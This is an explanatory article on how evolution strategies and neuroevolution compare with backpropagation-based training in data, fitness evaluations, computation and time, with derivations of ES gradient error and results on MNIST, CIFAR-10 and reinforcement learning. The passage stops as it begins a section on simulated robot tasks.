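# Sample efficiency of evolution strategies and neuroevolution compared with gradient descent

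## What is compared, and how efficiency is counted

Neuroevolution trains neural networks with evolutionary algorithms. A computer makes varied copies of a network, tests them, and keeps or averages the ones that score well. Almost all large networks in use today are instead trained by gradient descent, which works out how every adjustable number in the network should change and then changes them all at once. Both procedures can train the same network on the same task, but they use different amounts of data, tests, arithmetic and time. "Sample efficiency" can mean using little data or using few tests, and a method can be good by one measure and very bad by the other.

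The comparison matters for some forecasts of the computation needed for human-level AI, which start from the total computation that nervous systems performed over the evolutionary history that produced human brains (the "evolution anchor"). If artificial evolution needs many times more computation than gradient descent to reach an equally good network, that total may overstate what engineers need, because engineers can use gradients. The measured ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

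### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and applies layers of multiplication and addition to produce an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Running the network once on one input is called a forward pass. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, and a loss function expresses the mismatch between the output and that answer as a single number. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this number.

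The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of training examples (a mini-batch) instead of the whole training set, and the method is then called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD.

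An obvious way to estimate the gradient, called finite differences, is to change one parameter by a small amount $h$, run the network again, and measure how much the loss changed.

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{L(\theta + h e_i) - L(\theta)}{h}$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of parameters and $e_i$ is the unit vector for the $i$-th parameter. Estimating the full gradient for $n$ parameters takes $n+1$ evaluations of the loss, so a million-parameter network needs 1,000,001. The estimate is also inexact, because a large step $h$ distorts the slope and a tiny one amplifies rounding error.

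Backpropagation avoids nearly all of that work. It applies the chain rule backward from the loss, reusing at each layer the derivatives already computed for the layer above, and gets the whole gradient in one backward pass. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, sets out the underlying "cheap gradient principle", which is that computing the whole gradient takes as much work as computing the function itself, up to a constant factor that does not grow with $n$. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6, and typically between 2 and 3. Backpropagation does need extra memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass, and in the worst case storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

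The research group Epoch AI counted the operations in each layer of a neural network. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication per layer. The backward pass needs two, one to get the derivatives for the layer's own weights and one to pass the error signal to the layer below. The bottom layer skips the second because it has no layer below it. In a deep network, a backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. The ratio can fall to 1:1 when the bottom layer accounts for most of the computation, or rise to 3:1 when batches are so small that the weight update takes a noticeable share. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a forward pass takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter in many types of layer, so a forward and a backward pass together take about six.

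A forward and backward pass together take as much compute as three forward passes per example, and they give the slope in every direction at once. An evolutionary method that skips the backward pass uses a third as much compute per example, but this threefold reduction must be weighed against the number of candidates the method tests.

### Learning from reward

Many of the experiments that compare the two approaches come from reinforcement learning, where nobody supplies right answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes the set-up as an agent interacting with an environment, which might be a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent's policy (here, a neural network) takes in what the agent observes and picks an action, and the agent collects a reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, such as one game. The return from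 time $t$ is the sum of rewards from then on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 15 steps in the future counts for 0.86. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Backpropagation alone cannot compute how the return changes with the parameters. The parameters affect the return through the environment, and Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the algorithm has no access to the rules by which the environment moves from one state to the next, so it cannot apply the chain rule to them. Actions may also be discrete, such as left or right, in which case the return jumps as the parameters change and has no useful slope. The usual remedy is to add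 noise, trying random variations to see which ones do better.

Policy gradient methods put the noise into the actions. The network outputs a probability for each action and the agent draws one at random. Once the episode is over, backpropagation computes how each parameter affects the log-probability of the actions the agent actually took, and the algorithm weights that by the return $R$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

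Here $J$ is the expected return and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The effect, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to make actions more likely if they led to high returns and less likely if they led to low returns. Backpropagation runs only through the policy network, not through the environment.

Q-learning instead trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Training pushes each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, again by backpropagation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from experience that an earlier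 version of the policy collected. This affects how efficiency is counted, because one stored frame of a game can be used in many updates, so the method needs fewer frames but does more computation on each.

### Evolutionary methods

Evolution strategies and neuroevolution borrow their vocabulary loosely from biology. A candidate is one complete setting of the parameters, and a population is a collection of candidates. Mutation is a random change to a candidate's parameters. Fitness is a candidate's score on a task the engineer chose, and selection is any rule that lets high-scoring candidates shape the next round, or generation.

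An evolution strategy (ES), as the term is used here, keeps a single parameter vector, makes many copies of it with random noise added, and scores each copy. It then moves the vector by the average of the noise, weighted by score, which approximates a step along the gradient.

A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps the best members of a population and fills the next generation with mutated copies of them, sometimes mixing the parameters of two parents. It does not average scores to estimate a direction in which to update the parameters.

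The name "evolution strategy" has long covered a much wider class of algorithms, including some close to the GA just described. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the noisy copies in the newer kind of ES "pseudo-offspring", because they do not reproduce and the algorithm merges them all back into one point at every iteration. ES is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses fitness values but no derivatives. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, list what this allows, which includes networks built from whole numbers and objectives with no gradient.

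In reinforcement learning, ES and policy gradients both try random variations and reinforce what worked. According to *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026), a policy gradient method adds noise to the actions at every time step, while ES perturbs the parameters once, at the start of an episode, and keeps them fixed until it ends.

### Five things to count

Data means the training examples, game frames, simulator steps, or language model answers that a method uses. It matters most where it is hard to collect, as with a physical robot or labels that people write.

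A fitness evaluation is one test of one candidate, returning one score. Raj and Deb (2026), in *EvE*, observe that researchers who work on evolutionary algorithms normally set their compute budgets in this unit, because their methods have no gradient steps or epochs (passes through the training set) to count. The size of an evaluation varies, because one may mean 50 small images or thousands of frames of a game. The unit also leaves out the backward pass, so when a method backpropagates, the computation spent on gradients often goes uncounted. To correct this, Raj and Deb time every backward pass on the machine in use and count it as the equivalent number of forward passes.

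Measuring computation, in FLOP or in forward passes, accounts for both. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, which agrees with the three-to-one figure above.

Elapsed time depends on how many machines are available and how well the method can use them. ES is unusually easy to run in parallel. If the workers agree on their random seeds beforehand, each can reconstruct the others' noise, so Salimans and colleagues needed to send only one number per episode between workers. Policy gradient workers have to exchange whole gradients, with an entry for every parameter. A short training time may therefore reflect a large cluster as much as an efficient algorithm. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns more generally that no single measure of efficiency is enough when comparing network architectures, and that two measures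 can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Generations are the least useful unit. *NEVO-GSPT* (2026), which presents a method for evolving networks, compares 100 generations of evolution with 100 epochs of backpropagation on one laptop processor. Evolution took 14.58 seconds and backpropagation took 5.12, so backpropagation was almost three times faster per run. But each generation tests 100 networks, and evolution was about five times faster per network, at 0.0006 seconds against 0.0031. Neither ratio measures which method needed less computation to reach a given accuracy.

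### When an evaluation uses up data

In supervised learning, evolutionary methods can score every candidate on the same examples. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with mini-batches of 50 images, and in one set-up they scored 10,000 pseudo-offspring on each mini-batch. Each update therefore took 500,000 forward passes but used only 50 images. Sharing a mini-batch also makes the comparison between candidates fairer, and Raj and Deb do this in each iteration so that no candidate wins by drawing easy examples. Sarkar and colleagues held the batch at 16 sequences of text while raising the population from 2 to 1,048,576, so the computation per update grew but the data did not.

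Evolution can thus be thrifty with data and extravagant with evaluations in the same experiment.

In reinforcement learning, candidates cannot all be evaluated on the same data, because a policy's actions affect what it sees next. Two candidates that choose differently at the first step may face different situations from the second step on. Each candidate must therefore play its own episode, and every frame of that episode is new data. A thousand evaluations require at least a thousand episodes, so the amount of data grows with the number of evaluations. Training a language model on rewards is an intermediate case, since all candidates can attempt the same questions but each must generate its own answers.

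An invented example shows how much this matters. Take one update of one network on a batch of 50 labelled examples. Backpropagation runs all 50 forward and backward through the network. ES makes 1,000 candidates and scores each on the same 50. In a variant of ES that Zhang and colleagues also tried, each candidate gets its own random examples, here 50. Suppose a machine handles one example at a time, communication takes no time, and all three updates improve the network equally, which is an assumption that favours the two ES methods.

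| Cost of one update | Backpropagation | ES, shared batch | ES, separate batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 50 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Fitness evaluations | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forward passes | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Backward passes | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Computation, in forward passes | 150 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Elapsed time on 1 machine, in forward passes | 150 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
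| Elapsed time on 50,000 machines, in forward passes | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Counted in training examples, backpropagation and shared-batch ES tie. If the ES update were even slightly the better of the two, ES would be the more data-efficient method while using 333 times the computation. Counted in elapsed time, backpropagation wins easily on one machine and loses on 50,000, because it can split its batch over at most 50 machines and each of those still has to run a backward pass. (ES needs 25,000 machines before it pulls ahead.)

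If the task is instead a game, a policy gradient method might play 50 episodes per update while each of the 1,000 ES candidates plays one episode of the same length. With the same population size as before, ES now uses 20 times as much data, up from an equal amount, but only about 7 times as much computation, down from 333 times. The computation ratio is smaller than the data ratio because the policy gradient method uses as much computation as three forward passes at every step, while ES uses only one.

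## How evolution strategies estimate a gradient, and what each parameter costs

On a large network, an ES update from 1,000 candidates improves the network less than an update from one backpropagated gradient, although the earlier comparison treated them as equal. A thousand random perturbations of a few million parameters give only a very rough estimate of the gradient. How rough it is depends on the number of candidates and parameters.

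### Perturb, score, average, move

Salimans and colleagues start from a parameter vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries and repeat four steps.

1. Perturb. Draw $n$ noise vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, each with $d$ entries from a standard normal distribution, and form the candidates $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$. The noise scale $\sigma$ stays fixed during training.
2. Score. Run each candidate on the task and record its fitness $F_i$.
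3. Average. Multiply each noise vector by its candidate's score, add up the results and divide by $n\sigma$.
4. Move. Add this average to $\theta$, scaled by a learning rate $\alpha$.

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\left(F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\epsilon_n\right)$$

The update moves $\theta$ towards each candidate in proportion to its score. Because the noise vectors point in all directions, most of these movements cancel, leaving a net step in the directions that tended to score better. Salimans and colleagues replace the raw scores with ranks so that a single episode with an extreme score cannot dominate an update.

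### The objective that ES climbs

The average points along a gradient, but not quite the gradient of $F$. It estimates the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is the expected fitness of a randomly perturbed candidate:

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \int F(z)\, \pi(z \mid \theta)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is a candidate and $\pi(z \mid \theta)$ is the normal density centred on $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The derivation, which Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, set out for search distributions in general, rests on the fact that $\theta$ appears only in the density and not in $F$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

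$$\nabla_\theta F_\sigma = \int F(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\; \pi(z \mid \theta)\, dz = \mathbb{E}\left[F(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\right]$$

For the normal density, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta) = (z - \theta)/\sigma^2$, and since $z - \theta = \sigma\epsilon$, this equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta F_\sigma = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\, \epsilon\right]$$

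The sum in the third step of the algorithm is a sample estimate of the right-hand side. Averaging over the noise smooths any jumps in the fitness into slopes.

The blurring can change where the search goes. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares ES with ordinary finite differences on two-parameter landscapes. On one, fitness rose along a ridge that grew steadily narrower. Finite differences followed it to the end, while ES with $\sigma = 0.12$ got stuck partway because further along too many of its candidates would have fallen off the sides. On another, a strip of zero fitness cut across the slope. Finite differences stopped at the edge of the strip, but ES with $\sigma = 0.18$ crossed it because some of its candidates landed on the far side. On a ring-shaped landscape with a hole of zero fitness in the middle, ES with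 $\sigma = 0.16$ settled in the hole, where the fitness of $\theta$ itself was lowest but the average fitness of its candidates was highest.

When Lehman and colleagues cut the noise to 0.002 on that landscape, ES behaved much like finite differences. The small-noise case is the useful one for counting how many samples each parameter requires, because the smoothed gradient is close to the ordinary gradient and ES differs from gradient descent mainly in its sampling error.

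### What mirrored pairs remove

Part of the sampling error is easy to avoid. Close to $\theta$, a candidate's fitness is approximately

$$F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \approx F(\theta) + \sigma\, \epsilon \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Only the second term carries information about the slope. The algorithm multiplies the whole score by $\epsilon/\sigma$, so the constant $F(\theta)$ also enters the average, as the random vector $F(\theta)\epsilon/\sigma$. That vector averages to zero over infinitely many candidates, but in a finite population it is noise, and it gets larger as $\sigma$ gets smaller.

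A network with two parameters might have a current fitness of 10 and true slopes of 3 and −1. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the noise vector (1, 0.5), the candidate scores 10 + 0.1 × (3 − 0.5) = 10.25. Its contribution to the average is 10.25 × (1, 0.5) / 0.1 = (102.5, 51.25), which is far from the true gradient of (3, −1) because nearly all of it comes from the current fitness of 10.

A mirrored pair fixes this by also testing the opposite perturbation, $\theta - \sigma\epsilon$, and using the difference. For $N$ pairs the estimate becomes

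$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i \, \frac{F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i) - F(\theta - \sigma\epsilon_i)}{2\sigma}$$

In the example, the mirror candidate scores 9.75, the difference over $2\sigma$ is 2.5, and the pair contributes (2.5, 1.25). This is about the right size but would still move the second parameter the wrong way, because one pair measures the slope in only one direction. A second pair along (−0.5, 1) contributes (1.25, −2.5). The average of the two contributions, (1.875, −0.625), points exactly along the true gradient, but only because these two noise vectors happen to be perpendicular and equally long.

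The subtraction also cancels every even-order term in the expansion of $F$, including the curvature term. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, UNROLLED*, add that it cancels anything else the two candidates share, such as the difficulty of the questions, if both are evaluated on the same batch.

This method needs two evaluations per direction. Kaya and Hashemi propose an alternative that needs only one, in which the average score of all the other candidates is subtracted from each score. This removes most of the constant and leaves the expected update unchanged, and the same number of evaluations covers twice as many directions. In tests on blocks of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), it halved the mean squared error.

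### Error grows with the number of parameters

With the constant gone, what remains is the cost of probing a high-dimensional slope one random direction at a time. Suppose that $F$ is linear over the region the candidates cover. One mirrored pair then contributes exactly $(\epsilon \cdot g)\,\epsilon$. If the first axis lies along the gradient, the expected squared length of that contribution is

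$$|g|^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_1^2 \left(\epsilon_1^2 + \epsilon_2^2 + \dots + \epsilon_d^2\right)\right] = |g|^2 \left(3 + (d-1)\right) = (d+2)\,|g|^2$$

because $\epsilon_1^4$ averages 3 and each of the other products averages 1. The contribution is right on average, so subtracting the true gradient's $|g|^2$ leaves an expected squared error of $(d+1)|g|^2$. Averaging $N$ independent pairs divides this by $N$:

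$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat g - g|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\, |g|^2$$

Kaya and Hashemi prove this as the limiting case of a theorem about the low-rank perturbations that Sarkar and colleagues use to make ES computationally efficient on language models. These perturbations need far less memory traffic and barely increase the error. For a square weight matrix 4,096 wide, the lowest-rank perturbation increases it by 0.098%.

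The formula also gives the angle between the estimate and the truth. The estimate's squared length is about $|g|^2(1 + (d+1)/N)$, of which only $|g|^2$ lies along the gradient, so

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{N + d + 1}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient, and 0 means its direction is useless. With three million parameters and a single pair, the cosine is about 0.0006. While the number of pairs $N$ is far below the number of parameters $d$, the cosine grows as the square root of $N/d$, so doubling it takes four times as many pairs. Reaching 0.5 takes one pair for every three parameters.

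ES therefore needs many evaluations to estimate a gradient accurately. Finite differences recover the gradient of a linear function exactly with $d+1$ evaluations, while ES with the same budget in mirrored pairs reaches a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the true gradient. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have underexplored zeroth-order methods, but it still treats the number of evaluations as the basic obstacle, because that number grows in proportion to $d$ for both simple averaging and finite differences.

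### How much a rough gradient slows training

A rough estimate still points uphill on average, so training can work but takes more steps. If the loss curves equally in every direction, a step along an estimate with cosine $c$ makes $c^2$ times as much progress as a step along the true gradient, with each step at its best size. With one pair per step, $c^2$ is about $1/d$, so training needs about $d$ times as many steps.

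As long as $N$ is well below $d$, a step with $N$ pairs makes $N$ times the progress of a step with one pair but needs $N$ times as many evaluations, so the total number of evaluations changes little. The population size mainly determines how much of the work can run in parallel.

Proven bounds agree with this estimate. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, showed that methods using random normal directions usually need at most $d$ times more iterations than standard gradient methods. (A convex function has no separate local valleys to get stuck in.) Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied methods that measure the loss on a random data example at two points in each step. After $k$ steps the error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a method that uses the full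 gradient. Reaching the same error therefore takes $d$ times as many steps.

The error bounds in this theory depend heavily on being able to measure the same example twice. For the harder setting where each example can be measured only once, Duchi and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm whose error bound scales as $d^{16}/\sqrt{k}$.

They also proved that no method using only pairs of function values can beat the $\sqrt{d}$ penalty on every convex problem by more than constant and sometimes logarithmic factors, so choosing perturbations more cleverly will not remove it in general. This lower bound concerns the worst problem in a class, and a particular problem may be much easier. Neural network losses are also not convex, so we need experiments to find the size of the penalty on a real network.

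### Measurements on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They trained a four-layer network with 3,274,634 parameters on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using ES with $\sigma = 0.002$. At every update they also backpropagated through the same mini-batch of 50 images. They did not use this exact gradient for training, only to measure how well the ES estimate correlated with it. (With this many parameters, correlation and cosine are practically the same thing.)

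With 10,000 candidates per update, the correlation averaged 3.9% and changed little during training. After 2,000 updates, the network correctly classified an average of 96.99% of test images over five runs. SGD reached 98.69% in the same number of updates.

The calculation below, which appears in neither paper, uses these numbers to check the error formula that Kaya and Hashemi published years later. It substitutes the number of parameters and candidates into the cosine formula, first assuming that the candidates came in mirrored pairs, and then assuming that every candidate had its own noise vector and something else removed the constant term.

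| Candidates per update | Correlation measured | Formula, mirrored pairs | Formula, independent candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 274,000 | 20% | 20.0% | 27.8% |

The fit with mirrored pairs is very close, but Zhang and colleagues never mention pairs. They describe drawing noise vectors independently and weighting them by raw scores. As described, that procedure would leave the constant term in. The correlation would then be 3.9% only if the loss equaled 0.002 times the length of the gradient, so a loss of 0.1 would need a gradient of length 50. For the correlation to stay so steady, the loss would also have to keep that proportion throughout training, which seems unlikely.

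Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 candidates were probably 5,000 pairs, though the evidence from the software is indirect. They mention that 10,000 is also the population size in the code released by Salimans and colleagues. Ray's *Initial version of evolution strategies example*, which adapts that code for a distributed computing framework, runs every noise vector once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and counts both runs as episodes. Zhang and colleagues would have used pairs too if they built on the same code, but the matching population size doesn't prove that they did.

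Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many candidates ES would need to equal SGD, but populations above 100,000 took too much computation to train with. They instead ran SGD with random noise added to the exact gradient, adjusting the noise to set how closely the result correlated with it. At about 4% correlation, the learning curve of this noisy SGD was almost identical to that of real ES with 10,000 candidates, down to the small fluctuations. They then trained noisy SGD for 40,000 updates, 20 times at each setting. Plain SGD averaged 99.11% accuracy, noisy SGD at 20% correlation 98.99%, and noisy SGD at 4% correlation 98.39%. The 0.12-point gap between plain SGD and noisy SGD at 20% correlation is about the size of the variation between runs, and they treat the two methods as equivalent at that setting.

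Finally, they held the parameters fixed and kept adding candidates until the real ES estimate reached 20% correlation. That took about 274,000.

Matching SGD on this task would therefore take 274,000 forward passes per image at each update, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of about three. That is roughly 90,000 times the computation for the same amount of data. The 274,000 figure combines a measured correlation with a prediction from the proxy, because nobody trained the network with that many candidates. The run with 10,000 candidates used about 3,300 times as much computation per update as SGD and still ended with lower accuracy. The ratio at equal accuracy must be higher than 3,300, because SGD will have passed 96.99% before its 2,000th update.

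These ratios count only forward passes. Averaging the noise vectors adds work that grows with the number of candidates times the number of parameters. With 10,000 candidates, the averaging took Zhang and colleagues about 90 seconds per update on one processor. They reduced this time by having each candidate perturb only a random group of at most 5,000 parameters. This version needed 50,000 candidates to reach the same accuracy, but the averaging took only 1.4 seconds.

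Sharing one mini-batch among all candidates saves data but lowers accuracy somewhat. With 10,000 candidates, accuracy after 2,000 updates was 96.99% with a shared mini-batch and 97.44% when each candidate got its own random images. Zhang and colleagues used separate images for each candidate to train a much smaller network of 28,938 parameters. With 10,000 candidates, its accuracy levelled off around 98.7% and had not reached 99% after 20,000 updates. It reached 99% with 50,000 candidates, which they believed was a first for an evolutionary method.

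In *MNIST the Hard Way*, a set of lecture slides on the experiment, Saunders (2018) notes that 50,000 evaluations are approximately enough to train this network with plain finite differences. They are more than enough, since changing each parameter once would take 28,939. The 99% result is therefore evidence that ES can train a small network accurately when it uses more than one evaluation per parameter for each update, but it is little evidence about whether fewer would be enough.

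Zhang and colleagues call the additional computation that ES requires "clearly unwarranted" in supervised learning. They were interested in reinforcement learning, where gradient methods do not have an exact gradient either. They warn that results on MNIST may not carry over to other problems, even ones with a similar number of parameters.

### Effective dimension

The formula predicts the correlations on MNIST well, but the worst-case reasoning greatly underestimates how fast ES learns. By that reasoning, a correlation of 3.9% should give about 0.15% of the progress of exact gradient descent per update, so ES should need about 650 times as many updates as SGD. After the same 2,000 updates, however, ES was 1.7 percentage points behind SGD.

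Part of the explanation may be that SGD also follows a noisy gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that the exact gradients of two random mini-batches have a correlation of only 39%. The estimate of 650 also assumes that the loss curves equally in all 3,274,634 directions, which is almost certainly wrong.

Salimans and colleagues argue that the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of how hard a problem is for ES. Their example is a linear model that predicts $y$ as $x \cdot w$. If every feature is included twice, the model has two sets of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and predicts $x \cdot (w_1 + w_2)$. The problem is no harder, because only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ affects the prediction, and ES behaves exactly as it did on the original model if the noise and learning rate are rescaled. The paper says to halve both. The noise should actually be divided by $\sqrt{2}$, since independent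 noise on two copies adds up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise on one, but this does not affect the argument.

According to the error formula, doubling $d$ roughly doubles the squared error of the estimate. ES still learns just as fast, because all of the additional error lies in the direction that raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount, and moving in that direction changes no predictions. The estimate's correlation with the true gradient drops anyway, because errors in every direction lower it equally.

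The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Suppose that the loss curves equally in $k$ directions and is completely flat in the other $d - k$. Noise in the flat directions moves the parameters without changing the loss. The slowdown compared with exact gradient descent is then

$$1 + \frac{k+1}{N} \quad \text{instead of} \quad 1 + \frac{d+1}{N}$$

The effective dimension of a task, $k$, is the number of parameter directions that matter for it. In a real network the curvature varies continuously from steep to almost flat, so how much a direction matters is a matter of degree. The architecture alone does not determine the effective dimension, which also depends on the task and on where training starts. For example, a pretrained language model may have billions of parameters but a low effective dimension for a new task.

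Liu and colleagues propose restricting the perturbations to a subspace with $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is far below $d$, so that the variance grows with $r$ instead of $d$. ES can then estimate only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, so the choice of subspace matters.

### Larger image tasks

If effective dimension matters more than parameter count, a bigger network should not need proportionally more candidates. Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence on this in *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*. They used a variant of ES that also adapts each parameter's noise scale, and gave the lowest-scoring half of the candidates in each generation the same constant weight.

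Three networks, of about 30,000, 500,000 and 3 million parameters, were each trained on MNIST for 10,000 updates. With 1,000 candidates per update, accuracy was 98.57%, 97.36% and 96.54%, from the smallest network to the largest. With 50,000 candidates, it was 99.16%, 99.08% and 98.81%. Having a hundred times as many parameters therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points with 1,000 candidates and a third of a point with 50,000.

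The next experiments used CIFAR-10, a considerably harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the test accuracy of two networks after 20,000 updates.

| Parameters | SGD | ES, 10,000 candidates | ES, 50,000 | ES, 100,000 | ES, 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 358,629 | 88.70% | 80.03% | 86.32% | 88.17% | 89.48% |
| 895,973 | 88.79% | 81.48% | 87.08% | 88.47% | 89.08% |

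The larger network has 2.5 times as many parameters and did slightly better than the smaller one at every population size except the largest. Both matched SGD somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 candidates. If parameter count alone determined the penalty, the larger network would have needed about 2.5 times as many candidates to reach the same accuracy.

Evolution strategies seem to need more candidates on the harder task. With 10,000 candidates on MNIST, even the network with 3 million parameters came within about 0.6 points of SGD, whereas on CIFAR-10 a network with about a ninth as many parameters was still more than 8 points behind. One would expect this if the effective dimension depends on the task, although other differences between the two experiments could also contribute.

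Lenc and colleagues confirmed that giving each candidate its own images helps on MNIST, but they consistently found that candidates must share a batch on CIFAR-10. They suspect that different batches make the scores too noisy on the harder task. They settled on giving each worker machine its own batch of 256 images, shared by all the candidates on that machine. This did slightly better than using one batch for all machines, but it used more data per update.

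With 100,000 to 200,000 candidates, each ES update needs about 33,000 to 67,000 times as much computation per image as backpropagation. In tests with the smaller network, one update with 20,000 candidates took about 20 seconds on 50 graphics processors. At that speed, 20,000 updates with 200,000 candidates would take the same machines about 46 days. ES also fell short of SGD's best results, which were about 92% on both networks after 80,000 updates.

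Lenc and colleagues called training ordinary weights with ES "computationally impractical (although possible)". They instead used ES to choose which weights to keep in a sparse network, where most of the weights are zero. Keeping a weight is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so they used ES for that choice while SGD trained the values of the remaining weights. ES needed far fewer candidates to choose weights than to train them, and on a text-to-speech model the hybrid performed about as well as SGD combined with a standard pruning method.

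## Evolution strategies against policy gradients in reinforcement learning

On image classification, ES needed tens of thousands of times as much computation per update to match backpropagation. In the standard reinforcement learning comparisons, ES needed less than ten times as much data as policy gradients, and sometimes less data than they did. ES compares better here because backpropagation cannot pass through the environment, which makes the policy gradient a less accurate estimate. ES's own gradient estimates are no better than before. A policy gradient method can compute exactly how to make an action more likely, but it has to find out by trial whether the action was good. Both methods therefore work from noisy estimates, and the size of the gap depends on how noisy the estimates of one are relative to those of the other.

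### Noise and the length of an episode

Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two estimates. Both methods multiply the return $R$ of an episode by a random vector, which is the summed log-probability gradient for the plainest policy gradient and $\epsilon/\sigma$ for ES. If the return depends only weakly on any single action, which they take to be true of any hard problem, the variances approximately multiply:

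$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{policy gradient}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{ES}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\left[\epsilon/\sigma\right]$$

The sum in the first line has one uncorrelated term for each of the $T$ time steps, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$. ES draws its noise once per episode, however long the episode lasts.

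Suppose an agent starts choosing actions ten times as often in the same game. The plain policy gradient then needs about ten times as many episodes for an equally accurate estimate, and each episode has ten times as many steps, so the total number of steps grows about 100-fold. ES needs the same number of episodes, so its total grows only tenfold. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) compares the methods by the number of dimensions they search instead of by variance. In its example, random exploration of actions searches 6,000 dimensions, while random search over the parameters searches 17.

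Salimans and colleagues used the Atari game Pong to test whether episode length affects ES, letting the agent choose a new action every frame, or every second, third or fourth frame. ES learned about equally fast in all four cases and converged in around 100 updates. They did not run a policy gradient method for comparison, so the experiment confirms that ES is insensitive to episode length but does not measure how much worse a policy gradient method would have performed as episodes got longer.

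In practice, policy gradient methods avoid much of this noise. One way is discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective length of an episode is about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps even if the real length is 1,000. Another is a value function, which is a network trained to predict the return $V(s)$ to expect from each state. The algorithm can then judge an action by

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

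which is positive if the step turned out better than expected. This replaces the luck of a whole episode with the luck of one step.

Both remedies introduce bias. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward received 500 steps after the action that earned it counts for only 0.7% of its value, and an inaccurate value function will credit the wrong actions. Salimans and colleagues conclude that ES is attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available. They also say that discounting has been critical to the success of policy gradients on Atari, so by their argument ES should have its largest advantage on tasks other than the benchmarks below.

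### Simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues compared ES with a highly tuned version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used six tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, including balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure walk. Both methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. These networks have only a few thousand parameters, which suits ES much better than the millions in the image classifiers.

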